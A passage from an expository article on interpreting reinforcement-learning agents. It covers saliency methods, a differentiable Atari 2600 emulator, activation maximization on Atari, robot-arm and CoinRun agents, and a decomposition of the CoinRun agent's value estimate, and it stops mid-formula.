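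The same measurement works on inputs other than images. Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated arm to press one of four buttons, using both vision and signals about its own joints. When the buttons stayed in place, the joint signals had more saliency than the images, perhaps because the arm could repeat a learned movement without visual input. When the buttons moved during training, the buttons' saliency rose (p = 0.009). Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive.

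The saliency shares themselves are less reliable than the comparisons between agents. In the two-ball experiment, gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring all put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, where there were no objects. In Breakout, SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share for A2C and PPO than the other methods did. An object's size also affects its share. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share was substantially higher even before training, when the network could not have learned anything about it.

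## Gradients through an Atari console whose workings are fully known

The tests on Atari agents involved changing the game and watching the agent play, so they checked an explanation only against the changes someone thought to make. An Atari 2600 keeps the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. Even with only one replacement value per byte, there would be 2¹²⁸ combinations of bytes to replace, far too many to try. Someone who knows the mechanism can work out the response to any of these changes, without having to hope that the few they tried are typical.

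When a system's workings are unknown, how convincing an explanation looks is a poor guide to whether it is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper also cites similar reports in AI, where even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

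One remedy is to test methods on models with built-in, known behaviour, as the benchmark *XAI-Units* (2025) does. These models are usually simple, so a method that works on them may fail on something larger. An old games console is a useful middle case because it is complicated, but engineers know what every part does.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods from brain research on the MOS 6502, a chip nearly identical to the Atari's processor. An earlier project had photographed the chip and traced its wiring, which let them simulate all 3,510 transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They already knew what a good explanation would contain. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and moves bytes between an arithmetic unit and small stores called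 registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The first experiment broke transistors one at a time, forcing each permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and breaking any one of 1,565 stopped none. Another 186 were each necessary for only one game. These transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

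The lesion results correctly showed that breaking those transistors stopped that game. A map of them would be faithful for this one intervention but would not explain how the chip works. The map might also change if the transistors were forced off instead of on, much as occlusion maps change with the replacement value.

The other methods also found real patterns that were easy to misread:

- Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of the five examples shown had a direct role in setting it.
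- Granger causality, which asks whether one signal's past helps predict another's future, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds results of arithmetic). For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
- Non-negative matrix factorization reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. Some followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

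The factorization is the closest of these to the decomposition methods used on neural networks. Its components matched real signals, but knowing that a chip has a clock explains little about how it computes. Jonas and Kording also chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results. They compared these with 25 known signals and presented the clearest matches, so a few good matches among the 150 correlations are weaker evidence than they seem.

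The same methods may still work on neural networks despite these failures. Many trained networks spread a computation over many units and lose little when one is removed, whereas nearly half of the chip's transistors were indispensable. The experiment was also limited because starting a game uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the experimenter also controlled which instructions the chip was running. They recommend checking methods on processors before trusting them on brains.

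### Making the console differentiable

That test could not include gradient methods, because a transistor is either on or off and has no slope to measure. In June 2026, a team removed this obstacle by rebuilding the whole Atari 2600 as a differentiable program. They wrote two versions, jutari and jaxtari, largely with AI coding agents. Both exactly matched an existing emulator's memory and pixels on all 64 supported games, though the comparisons covered only 30 frames for memory and 60 for the screen.

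The rebuilt console treats the game cartridge like a network's weights and replaces each hard operation with one that has a derivative. To read memory cell a, it multiplies the whole memory r by a one-hot vector, which is 1 at position a and 0 elsewhere:

read(r, a) = Σᵢ [i = a] rᵢ = rₐ.

If the memory holds (7, 3, 9) and the program reads the last cell, the product is 0 × 7 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 9 = 9. Its derivative is 1 with respect to the contents of the last cell and 0 with respect to the contents of the others. It has no useful derivative with respect to the address, because addresses are whole numbers and can't change by a small amount such as 0.1.

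Branches need more work. A branch instruction checks a flag and either continues at the next address, p, or jumps ahead by δ. The differentiable version writes the flag as z = 1 for a jump and z = −1 for no jump, and blends the two destinations with a sigmoid gate, a smooth curve σ that rises from 0 to 1:

soft address = p + σ(αz) × δ,

where α sets how sharply the gate switches. With p = 100, δ = 20, z = 1 and α = 6, the soft address is 119.95, and a processor can't run the instruction at address 119.95. The console therefore uses a straight-through estimator:

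result = soft + stop(hard − soft).

The stop function returns its input unchanged, but its derivative is zero. The soft terms cancel in the forward pass, so the program jumps to exactly 120. In the backward pass, only the derivative of the soft address remains, which is αg(1 − g)δ with g = σ(αz).

The emulator's developers prove that these changes never alter the game. Let Φ_H be the function that advances the ordinary console by one step and Φ_S its differentiable counterpart. For every state x that the console can reach, and every finite setting of the smoothing,

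Φ_S(x) = Φ_H(x).

Each operation returns the same value in both versions, so one full step does too. Two runs that start in the same state therefore stay identical for any number of steps. Rounding can't make them differ, because every quantity in the console is an integer small enough for the computer to store exactly.

The theorem guarantees the game, not the gradients. The expression soft + stop(hard − soft) equals the hard value whatever the soft function is, so an absurd choice would satisfy the theorem equally well. Even sensible choices give very different gradients, as the branch above shows:

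| Sharpness α | Soft address | Address the program uses | Substitute derivative with respect to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 117.62 | 120 | 4.20 |
| 6 | 119.95 | 120 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 120.00 | 120 | below 0.000001 |

The developers also ran the console without the correction, rounding the blended values instead. For a jump of distance δ, the rounded address is right as long as |δ|/(1 + e^α) is below ½. The processor's longest jump is 127, so α = 6 is always enough. At α = 5, Space Invaders diverged from the real game after 1,216 instructions. Memory reads have a similar limit, because the relaxed version mixes in neighbouring bytes. With slightly too much mixing, the game was still recognizable but lost a column of invaders, so any gradient taken from it would be for a slightly different game.

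### The joystick and the cannon

The developers tested the gradients on a real Space Invaders cartridge, 35 seconds after starting it. Pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right, so a correct map of the joystick's effect should mark the cannon. But the plain gradient was zero at every pixel, so using it as a saliency map would lead to the false conclusion that the joystick has no effect on the screen.

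The gradient disappears where the console turns the cannon's position into pixels. The console draws the cannon at a whole-numbered column, which works like a memory address, and the picture has no derivative with respect to that column. By the chain rule, the derivative of a pixel with respect to the joystick is the product of the derivatives along the path between them, so a single zero makes the whole product zero.

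The remedy is to let the position vary smoothly when calculating the gradient. For an object one pixel wide at position q, a triangular sampler sets the brightness of column j to

max(0, 1 − |j − q|).

At q = 10, column 10 has brightness 1 and its neighbours have 0. At q = 10.3, column 10 has brightness 0.7 and column 11 has 0.3. Moving the object right therefore darkens column 10 and brightens column 11, both at a rate of 1 per unit of q. In a wider object, each inner column gains as much brightness from one side as it loses to the other, so only the edges change.

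The Space Invaders map showed the same pattern, with all of its weight on the edges of the cannon. The developers then asked the reverse question, which joystick direction would move the cannon right:

| Joystick direction | Gradient with the sampler | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +35.7 | 0 |
| Left | −35.7 | 0 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

The signs are correct, and so are the zeros for up and down, which don't move the cannon in this game. But the developers knew where the gradient broke and placed the sampler over the cannon's position, so we would expect the map to pick out the cannon. A harder test would require the method to find the broken step itself. The map also covers only the joystick's immediate effect. A full account would include the invaders destroyed a few seconds later, since the cannon's position can determine which ones a shot hits.

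### Why integrated gradients don't help

Integrated gradients avoid the false zeros caused by saturation, but they can't handle a hard step like the one in Space Invaders. Take

f(x) = 1 if x ≥ ½, and 0 otherwise,

with a baseline of 0 and a real input of 1. The output changes from 0 to 1, but the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. A program that averages the slopes gets 0. The guarantee that the scores add up to the change in output fails because it assumes a function without jumps.

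Replacing the step with the sigmoid σ(20(x − ½)) brings the score to 0.9999. Setting x to 0 and running the original function again gives the exact change of 1 without any smoothing. For an input with only a few possible values, switching between them is usually simpler than repairing the gradient, and the result doesn't depend on the sharpness chosen for a sigmoid.

Discrete inputs don't always block gradients. A recommender uses a product's number to look up a list of learned values, just as the console uses an address to read memory. Those values have useful gradients even though the number doesn't. A network that receives a separate 0 or 1 for each possible symbol, such as a knight on a chess square, also has ordinary gradients. These can be misleading, but they aren't forced to be zero.

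Gradient explanations also have problems when they cover several steps of a game. An agent's network may respond smoothly to pixels, but the agent then picks one action from a short list, and the console may use that action to choose a position or a branch. A gradient from the current screen to a later one has to pass through all of these choices. If it is exactly zero, the most likely reason is one of these discrete choices, so a zero gradient is not enough to conclude that the input has no influence. Changing the input and replaying the game tests this directly.

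*WOMBAT* (2026), a test of saliency methods on molecules, shows that knowing the inner steps can expose the opposite error. In some molecules, it traces how a tiny change to an atom outside the relevant group passes through successive activations and changes the output. The resulting spike in the gradient helps cause integrated gradients to fail on those molecules.

### From one demonstration to a ranking

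The emulator's developers present Space Invaders as a proof of concept and do not rank saliency methods. They used no trained agent, so their gradients explain only the console. Connecting an agent would let researchers trace how its actions change the screen, but the reasons for those actions would still lie in learned weights that nobody understands. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have used the emulator to rank saliency methods.

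*FlyHack* (2026) makes such a comparison for another system, a vision network whose connections follow a biological wiring diagram. It intervenes on each connection separately, measures the effect, and checks how well two gradient methods predict it. This approach does not require knowing the mechanism beforehand, but the network must be small enough to test every connection, and combinations of connections are left out.

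Attribution patching, one of the two methods, multiplies the gradient by the planned change in a connection's signal to estimate the effect of replacing that signal. Suppose two connections have signals of 5 and 1, averages of 4.8 and 3, and equal gradients of 1. Replacing the signals with zero changes them by 5 and 1, so the first connection has the larger estimated effect. Replacing them with their averages changes them by 0.2 and 2, so the second connection has the larger estimated effect.

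*FlyHack* found that the accuracy of patching scores depended mostly on the choice of replacement value. When the test replaced signals with averages, scores calculated for the same replacement had a mean rank correlation of 0.872 with the true effects. Scores calculated for replacement with zero had a mean correlation of only 0.126, even though they used gradients from the same networks.

Even matched scores missed important connections. Listing the 20 most influential connections for each of two behaviours in each of ten models gave 400 entries. Integrated gradients ranked 127 of these outside its own top 40, and attribution patching ranked 72 outside its own. A similar test should be feasible on the Atari, whose memory holds only 1,024 bits. One could flip each bit in turn, run the game forward and compare the new screen with each saliency method's prediction.

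## Activation maximization on game and robot agents

Activation maximization constructs a screen that strongly activates a unit in the agent's network, whereas a saliency map explains the agent's response to a screen that someone has already chosen. In principle, it could show what a unit responds to without anyone waiting for the right moment in a game. Several groups tried it between 2018 and 2020 on agents that play games or control robot arms. Many of the resulting images were unreadable, and it is often unclear how much of a readable image comes from the agent.

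### Keeping the search realistic

Even on image classifiers, the search needs restrictions to avoid fine noise. Simonyan and colleagues penalised large pixel values, which typically gives a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour, according to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017). A penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, favours smooth images.

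Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so the search in effect maximizes the unit's average response over many shifts. Suppose a unit responds to vertical stripes w pixels wide that alternate between +1 and −1, and its response to perfectly aligned stripes is 1. Shifting the stripes by one pixel changes the response to

1 − 2/w.

For stripes one pixel wide, the shifted response is −1, so the average over the two positions is 0 and drawing them gains nothing. For stripes eight pixels wide, the shifted response is 0.75 and the average is 0.875. Jitter therefore removes fine noise and keeps larger shapes. It assumes a shifted image still means the same thing, which is true of a ladybug in a photograph but less so of a game screen, where the score and often the player have fixed positions.

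A learned image prior is a stronger restriction. A generator g is a network that turns a short list of numbers z, the latent vector, into a realistic image. The search changes z instead of the pixels:

z* = argmax f(g(z)) − λ‖z‖².

It can then reach only those images that the generator is able to draw.

These aids have not fully solved the problem even for photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that current methods still often produce unrecognizable images with repeated patterns, and proposes matching the result to the distribution of real images. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the search to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The search starts from an image the model produced with the target feature turned up, so that image may already show the feature's effect.

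### Stacks of four Atari frames

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) ran the search on agents trained with DQN and with Rainbow, a more elaborate version of DQN. These agents read four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so the search had to set 28,224 values at once. It started from noise and mostly used jitter alone, but for some images it also penalized total variation and pixels that did not contribute to the response.

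Units in the first layer produced edge patterns, much like those in image classifiers. Results for deeper layers were mixed. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, one of three Rainbow units produced what look like traffic lanes. In the submarine game Seaquest, the first output of a Rainbow agent produced shapes resembling submarines and the seabed, while the outputs of a DQN agent produced nothing readable. However, the two agents' outputs mean different things, because a DQN output is a Q-value, while each Rainbow output is the estimated probability of a particular return, and the first corresponds to a very low return.

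The search doesn't require the four frames to be consistent, so an object that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next might reflect something the unit detects or just the lack of a constraint. Such and colleagues checked this by finding the patches of real game screens that activated each unit most. One Rainbow unit, whose optimized frames contained blinking shapes, responded most when the submarine was blinking and about to run out of oxygen, which is good evidence that the unit does detect blinking. Another unit responded most when the submarine was near the surface, which its optimized picture had not made clear. Such and colleagues also tuned the penalties by hand to improve some of the images, so a resemblance to the game is weaker evidence than it would be with fixed settings.

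Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal had less success in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019). Their direct search on a DQN agent converged to fooling images, which score highly but look nothing like the game. Total variation, blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping did not help. They concluded that the features these agents learn are too simple to rebuild a typical screen. The two studies had consistent results for DQN's outputs, and the more encouraging images came mainly from Rainbow.

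### Robot arms and a red ball

The search gave more readable results on robot arms. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained two simulated arms, Fetch and Jaco, to reach for a red ball using a camera. Some agents trained with domain randomization, which changed the colours and textures of everything except the ball at every time step. Some agents also received signals about the arm's joints. The search took only 20 steps, each with random scaling, jitter and blurring.

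In agents trained with randomization, pictures for the second of the two convolutional layers showed red areas surrounded by blue-green, much like the ball against a contrasting background. Fetch agents trained without randomization had many plain red filters, which suggests that they found the ball by colour alone. A behavioural test partly supports this. When Dai and colleagues placed a red cube in the scene, Fetch agents with joint signals reached the ball in 24% of trials if trained without randomization and in 96% if trained with it.

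The same interpretation fails for the Jaco agents. They had structured colour patterns in the second layer even without randomization, yet the red cube cut their success rate from over 99% to about 26%. A more detailed picture therefore did not guarantee that an agent could tell a ball from a cube.

The pictures also became less useful closer to the output. For the policy and value estimates, the search produced large-scale patterns that Dai and colleagues could not interpret. The search held the joint signals and the network's memory at zero, a combination an agent would rarely encounter in the middle of a task. Perhaps the second-layer filters were readable because a plain red ball is simple enough for an early layer to represent almost completely.

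An almost black picture does not show that a filter is unimportant. One filter in the first layer of a Jaco agent produced such a picture, yet removing the filter lowered the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%.

### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

The most thorough attempt on a game agent, from 2020, used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids saws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of each level. A program generates a new layout for every level, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing one route. The agent's network had five convolutional layers and took one 64-by-64 colour image at a time as input, which avoided the problem of inconsistent frames.

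The research team ran the same search on this network and on a standard image classifier. First-layer pictures were comparable. Beyond the first layer, the classifier still gave detailed patterns, while the CoinRun network gave only featureless clouds of colour. The team then tried several remedies:

- They increased and decreased the jitter, which had been up to 2 pixels for the first layer and 8 for the deeper one. They considered rotation and scaling less suitable, because objects in the game don't turn or change size in that way.
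- They penalized strong first-layer activations because the pictures tended toward extreme colours such as pure red, black or cyan. The areas of extreme colour shrank, but the pictures became no clearer.
- They changed the target of the search. One version looked for an image whose activations pointed in the same direction as those of a real screen, and another maximized combinations of channels instead of single ones.
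- They retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics, and also tried adding noise to each pixel or across neighbouring pixels. They briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs altered to mislead it.

None of this made the pictures noticeably better. The team's explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual skill. The game contains only a few visual patterns, so a network can recognize an object from a small group of pixels. This shortcut works on game screens but gives unpredictable results on the far wider range of images the search can reach.

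Activation maximization can produce an unrecognizable image even for a unit that reliably detects an object. Suppose a unit computes p − q, where p and q are the brightnesses of two pixels, and on game screens p is much higher than q only at the edge of a coin. The unit then detects coins reliably during play. Activation maximization makes p as high and q as low as possible and leaves every other pixel unchanged, because no other pixel affects the unit. The resulting image correctly maximizes the unit's activation, but nobody could recognize a coin in it.

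The shortcut explanation is plausible and accounts for the extreme colours, but the evidence for it is indirect. Random graphics should have made shortcuts harder, yet they did not improve the pictures. The team replied that simple shortcuts still work in the modified game, and suggested that variety may matter only relative to what the task demands. This fits their wider hypothesis that readable features depend on varied training data, but it makes the explanation difficult to refute. The robot arm results complicate the explanation further, since Fetch agents had readable red filters even without varied scenes. A more direct test would be to paste the few suspected pixels onto a screen without a coin and see whether the unit responds.

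### Examples from real play

Real game screens revealed recognizable features in a layer where activation maximization had produced clouds of colour. The CoinRun team ran a few thousand screens from the agent's play through the network, grouped the layer's channels into 16 combinations, and found the screen patches that activated each combination most. Several combinations were easy to label, including ones for coins, saws, the left ends of platforms and the corners of boxes.

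A feature's strongest examples can still fail to show everything it detects. CoinRun shows the agent's speed as two shaded squares in the top left corner of the screen, and a feature may detect speed there and an unrelated object elsewhere. To find such cases, the team picked the game image with the strongest activation at each screen position. Although a short list of the coin feature's best patches could have shown only coins, the feature also responded strongly to a white speed square, which indicates that the agent is moving right at full speed.

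Examples also can't show an input that never occurred. Zhu and Cangelosi add that strong examples may not form a coherent summary of what a unit does. If two things always appear together, such as a coin and the long wall near the end of a CoinRun level, the examples can't show which one the unit detects.

### A prior can add what the unit ignores

One formula covers both the unaided search and the choice of real examples:

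x* = argmax f(x) + λ log p(x),

where p(x) is how likely the input is under the prior. With λ = 0, nothing stops the search from going off-distribution. With a very large λ, it returns a typical screen whatever the unit computes. Choosing among recorded screens amounts to giving every other image a probability of zero.

Moderate values of λ have a less obvious problem. Let x₁ measure how visible a coin is and x₂ how visible a long wall is, each relative to its average and with variance 1. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.9 and follow a normal distribution, and the unit responds only to the coin, so f = x₁. The solution is

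x* = (1/λ) × (1, 0.9).

The picture shows the wall almost as strongly as the coin, although the unit ignores walls. Adjusting λ makes the whole picture stronger or weaker but does not change the proportion of wall to coin. Treating coins and walls as independent would remove the wall in this example, but in a real network it might produce a scene unlike any in training, and the unit's response to that scene could be misleading. Finding out whether the wall matters requires adding or removing it without changing the coin and measuring the unit's response.

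### Agent weaknesses found with a generator

Rupprecht and colleagues replaced the direct search with a search through a generator's latent vectors. Their generator was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each screen into a latent vector, here of 100 numbers, and to rebuild the screen from it, while keeping the vectors close to a normal distribution. They trained it on 10,000 frames of the agent's own play.

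Ordinary autoencoders tend to blur out small objects, such as the ball in Pong, because a few pixels contribute little to the total error. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore gave more weight to pixels with high saliency. They also penalized any difference between the agent's responses to a real screen and to the rebuilt one.

The search could aim at one action or at a kind of situation. For example, they used a smooth version of the highest Q-value,

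T(q) = Σ qᵢe^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ).

For Q-values of 1, 2 and 4 with β = 3, T is 3.99, close to the true maximum of 4. Minimizing T finds screens on which even the best action looks bad. Maximizing the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values finds screens on which the choice of action seems to matter a lot.

The method produced recognizable pictures for 50 Atari games. When Rupprecht and colleagues generated pictures that maximized individual actions in Seaquest, many showed very little oxygen left. Low oxygen appeared even for actions other than going up, the only sensible action at that point. They inferred that the agent had not learned to surface for air, and then confirmed that suffocation was its main cause of death.

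The deaths are stronger evidence of the weakness than the pictures. An agent that often suffocates spends many frames with little oxygen, and the generator was trained on those frames, so low oxygen might appear in many pictures whatever the search maximizes. Comparing the optimized pictures with random samples from the same generator would show how much the search added. Watching the game can also reveal this weakness. Such and colleagues watched videos of agents trained with three other algorithms and noticed that they dived to the bottom and kept shooting until their oxygen ran out.

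In a driving simulator, pictures that maximized braking included empty roads, which suggested that the agent sometimes braked for no reason. In another experiment, the agent trained among pedestrians who crossed only when it was safe. Rupprecht and colleagues generated 16 scenes with low expected reward. These contained cars and traffic lights, but none showed the agent's car about to hit a person. They concluded that the agent did not recognize the danger. When they moved it to an environment with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over.

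The follow-up test is again convincing, but the pictures are ambiguous. An environment with careful pedestrians would have given the generator few near-collisions to train on, so it may have been unable to produce one. A good control would use the same generator with an agent trained among distracted pedestrians. If near-collisions were still missing, the generator would be the likely reason.

### Does the generator stay near reachable states?

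Defenders of this approach can reply that a prior is harmless if it only keeps the search near states the game can reach. Rupprecht and colleagues' own results allow a partial test of this. They let agents play while seeing only rebuilt screens. If a generator preserves everything the agent uses, the score should not fall. These are average scores over 20 runs:

| Game | Real screens | Standard autoencoder | Full generator |
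|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14 | −8 | 14 |
| Atlantis | 108 | 95 | 109 |
| Q-Bert | 64 | 26 | 31 |

The full generator passes on Pong and Atlantis, but on Q-Bert the agent loses more than half its score, so the generator omits or distorts some of the information this agent needs. Any picture made with that generator would omit or distort the same information.

Even a perfect score on this test would not show that the generator is accurate on the extreme screens the search selects, because the test rebuilds ordinary ones. Suppose 1,000 candidate screens are equally good, but errors in the generator change their scores by random amounts, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring candidate would be overrated by about 3.2 on average.

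*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes this problem for planners that choose actions using a learned model of the environment. Optimization can concentrate on errors that are rare in the training data and move outside the range of situations the data cover. Its method separately checks the predicted end state and adjusts the chosen actions to make them permissible.

Rupprecht and colleagues also compared each generated driving scene with its closest training frame. In 73% of samples, more than a fifth of the pixels differed substantially. They present this as evidence that the generator can create new situations and not just copy its training data. But a new scene may be impossible, for instance if it blends two enemy positions. Ruling this out would require finding a matching state in the simulator.

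The generator produced reasonable pictures even for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the DQN agent had learned no meaningful policy. This shows how strong the prior can be, so a picture's realism is weak evidence of what the agent has learned.

### Optimized time series

Time series pose the same problem, but one can measure more directly how far a result lies from the data. *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series* (Schlegel, Keim and Sutter, 2024) applied activation maximization to a network that classifies 500-point recordings from car engines with 95% accuracy on test data. Its method, Sequence Dreaming, starts from a real series and changes it to move its activation toward a chosen target. The method penalizes extreme values and jumps between neighbouring points, blurs the series, and keeps it within set limits.

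They measured the results with the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses how far a point lies from the average in standard deviations, allowing for correlations. The table gives the version of Sequence Dreaming that aims for a typical member of each class:

| Measured on | Class | Farthest training series | Optimized series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network activations | 0 | 5.18 | 1.63 |
| Network activations | 1 | 4.61 | 1.32 |
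| The series itself | 0 | 55.53 | 123,537,051 |
| The series itself | 1 | 33.88 | 56,484,405 |

The activations of each optimized series look entirely ordinary, but the series itself is about two million times as far from the average as any training example. These distances exaggerate how unusual the series would look in a plot. If two neighbouring readings normally differ by only 0.001, a series in which they differ by 1 is 1,000 standard deviations away, even if both readings are individually normal. Schlegel and colleagues therefore consider this distance measure a poor fit for raw series.

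They suggest that the network has learned more abstract patterns than the data show directly. The network may also be insensitive to many changes that never occur in real recordings. Either way, normal activations don't establish that an input is realistic. This weakens the case for judging a generator by whether an agent responds to generated screens as it does to real ones.

One alternative is to search over the frequencies of a series. Schlegel and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind. Its result for class 1 had a distance of 54, not far beyond the training data, but its result for class 0 had a distance of 23,842. Restricting the search to frequencies also tends to make the resulting series look periodic.

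Long series also make the search harder. In 2022, *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features* noted that earlier searches over the points of a series had used samples of only about 30 points and worked poorly at the hundreds or thousands of points needed for brain recordings. In 2019, *Deep Learning With EEG Spectrograms in Rapid Eye Movement Behavior Disorder* avoided raw series by turning brain recordings into images of frequency against time. The search then showed bursts of activity at lower frequencies for the Parkinson's disease group than for healthy people. This agrees with other research on the disease, which makes the result plausible but doesn't test whether the network relies on those bursts. As of December 2026, no newer test of activation maximization on time series appears to resolve these problems.

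### Whole trajectories for agents with memory

The response of an agent with a recurrent memory depends on what came before as well as the current screen, so a single screen is not enough to explain it. Chiswick, Braun and colleagues point out in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization* that such an agent can also use the environment as a memory, for example by moving to a place that determines what it sees next. Unrealistic images destroy the information stored in the environment. The search for images that maximize activation also needs gradients through the environment, which an ordinary game does not provide.

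Their solution is to train a differentiable simulator that generates whole sequences of screens and actions from a latent vector. The agent acts inside the simulator, and the search adjusts the vector to change what happens. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft from the same project, stresses that the simulator replaces the game and is not a model that the agent uses.

Chiswick and colleagues used this search to find sequences with a high or low value estimate, and sequences in which the average value rises or falls between the first half and the second. Sequences with such a change could help someone find the event that changes an agent's prospects, which a single optimized frame can't do. The researchers also searched for chosen series of actions and for strong activity in individual memory units.

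Errors in the simulator can accumulate from one step to the next, and the search may exploit them. Replaying the generated actions in the real game from a matching state would show whether a sequence is possible. Tests of simulators are becoming more systematic. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for valid inputs on which a learned simulator predicts wrongly, then confirms each failure with different random seeds and small permitted changes to the input.

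Researchers can also search for an agent's weaknesses without generating images. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) gives a language model examples of a navigation agent's successes and failures and asks it for measurable factors that might separate them. It keeps a factor only if the agent's success rate differs enough between episodes with low and high values of that factor. The method avoids the off-distribution problem because these episodes actually happened. However, a factor that predicts failure may not cause it, and the method does not identify which units inside the network are responsible.

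## Decomposing the CoinRun agent

On the 2020 CoinRun network, the same team had much more success with decomposition than with activation maximization, which produced only clouds of colour. They split the network's value estimate into contributions from a few features, most of which a person could name. They then deleted two of those features from the network and counted how often the agent died from each cause.

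### The game and the network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The player's character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right. The space between them contains stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, boxes to stand on and lava-filled chasms. Touching a hazard ends the level, and collecting the coin earns the only reward.

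The 2020 team's network has no memory, so it gets the character's speed only from the two shaded squares in the corner of the frame. The first ranges from black for full speed left to white for full speed right, and the second from black for full speed down to white for full speed up. An explanation of one frame can therefore cover all the information available to the network.

The network outputs probabilities for nine actions and a value estimate. Since the coin is the only reward, the value estimate amounts to the probability of reaching it, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for each remaining step. A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps is worth 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. An object can therefore change the value because it is dangerous or because it shows how far away the end is.

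After about 2 billion steps of training, the agent failed roughly one level in 200. The team had modified a standard design to make the network easier to interpret. Using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 seemed to help most. As a result, the features that identify objects were concentrated in the third layer. Features in the other layers were much harder to name. Those in the earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorized colour patterns, while those in the later layers mixed several kinds of object.

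### Splitting the value estimate

Let A be the activations of the third layer and F the rest of the network, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The team applied integrated gradients to A instead of to the pixels, with zero activations as the baseline. The contribution of channel k at screen position p is

Cₚₖ = Aₚₖ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂Aₚₖ (αA) dα.

The contributions add up to V(x) − F(0), apart from a small error from approximating the integral with ten points. A positive contribution raises the estimated chance of success, and a negative one lowers it. Zero is a reasonable baseline because F(0) was of the same order as the average value estimate, although probably no real screen would set the whole layer to zero.

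Contributions from 32 channels at every position are still far too many numbers to read, so the team reduced them with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). They computed contributions for a few thousand frames and arranged them in a table with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. NMF approximates each row as a non-negative combination of a few shared directions.

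The team first applied NMF to the activations, but applying it to the contributions worked better. Suppose a wall gives its channel an activation of 5, and each unit of activation raises the value by 0.001. A buzzsaw gives its channel an activation of 1, but each unit lowers the value by 0.06. NMF on activations favours the wall, because 5 is larger than 1. The wall contributes 0.005 and the buzzsaw contributes −0.06, so NMF on contributions favours the buzzsaw.

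Contributions can be negative, which NMF doesn't allow, so the team split each row into its positive part and the size of its negative part, and stacked the two as separate rows. For example, (0.04, −0.06) becomes (0.04, 0) and (0, 0.06). Both rows use the same columns, so a single direction can describe a feature that contributes positively in one place and negatively in another. The team could instead have placed the two parts side by side as separate columns, but a channel's positive and negative contributions could then have ended up in different directions.

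With only four directions, this method picked out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixture of the agent and enemies moving right. The first four directions from activations were a short wall, the speed squares or the left edge of the screen, a long wall, and the left end of a platform. These are real features of the game, but they matter less to the agent's chances of success.

The NMF directions were nearly one-hot, with almost all of each direction's weight on a single channel, so NMF was mainly a way to choose which channels to look at. This was possible because training had already produced channels that respond to recognizable objects. A network that spreads each object over many channels would be a harder test.

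### Failures and false detections

The team built an interface that plays a recorded game and colours each frame by feature, with separate views for features that raise and lower the agent's estimate of its chance of success. They used it to examine a few of the agent's failures. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the platform the agent was about to land on dropped below the visible area. Both explanations are plausible for an agent without memory, but the team chose the examples by hand and did not replay them with the buzzsaw or platform kept in view.

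They also searched for moments when the value estimate was wrong, using a score built from the surprise at each step,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

This is positive when the reward plus the new value estimate exceeds the old estimate. In one such case, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame. The interface attributed the jump to the coin feature, which had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall. In a case where the value fell, from 94% to 85%, the buzzsaw feature had caused the drop by responding to the agent's own character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background.

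These cases are more informative than a map that highlights a real buzzsaw, because no viewer would expect the agent to mistake a background shape for a coin. The errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

### Deleting a feature

To test whether the agent really used these features, the team edited the network's weights. Let v be the direction of one feature. They changed the next layer so that, at every position, it receives

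a − (v·a / ‖v‖²) v

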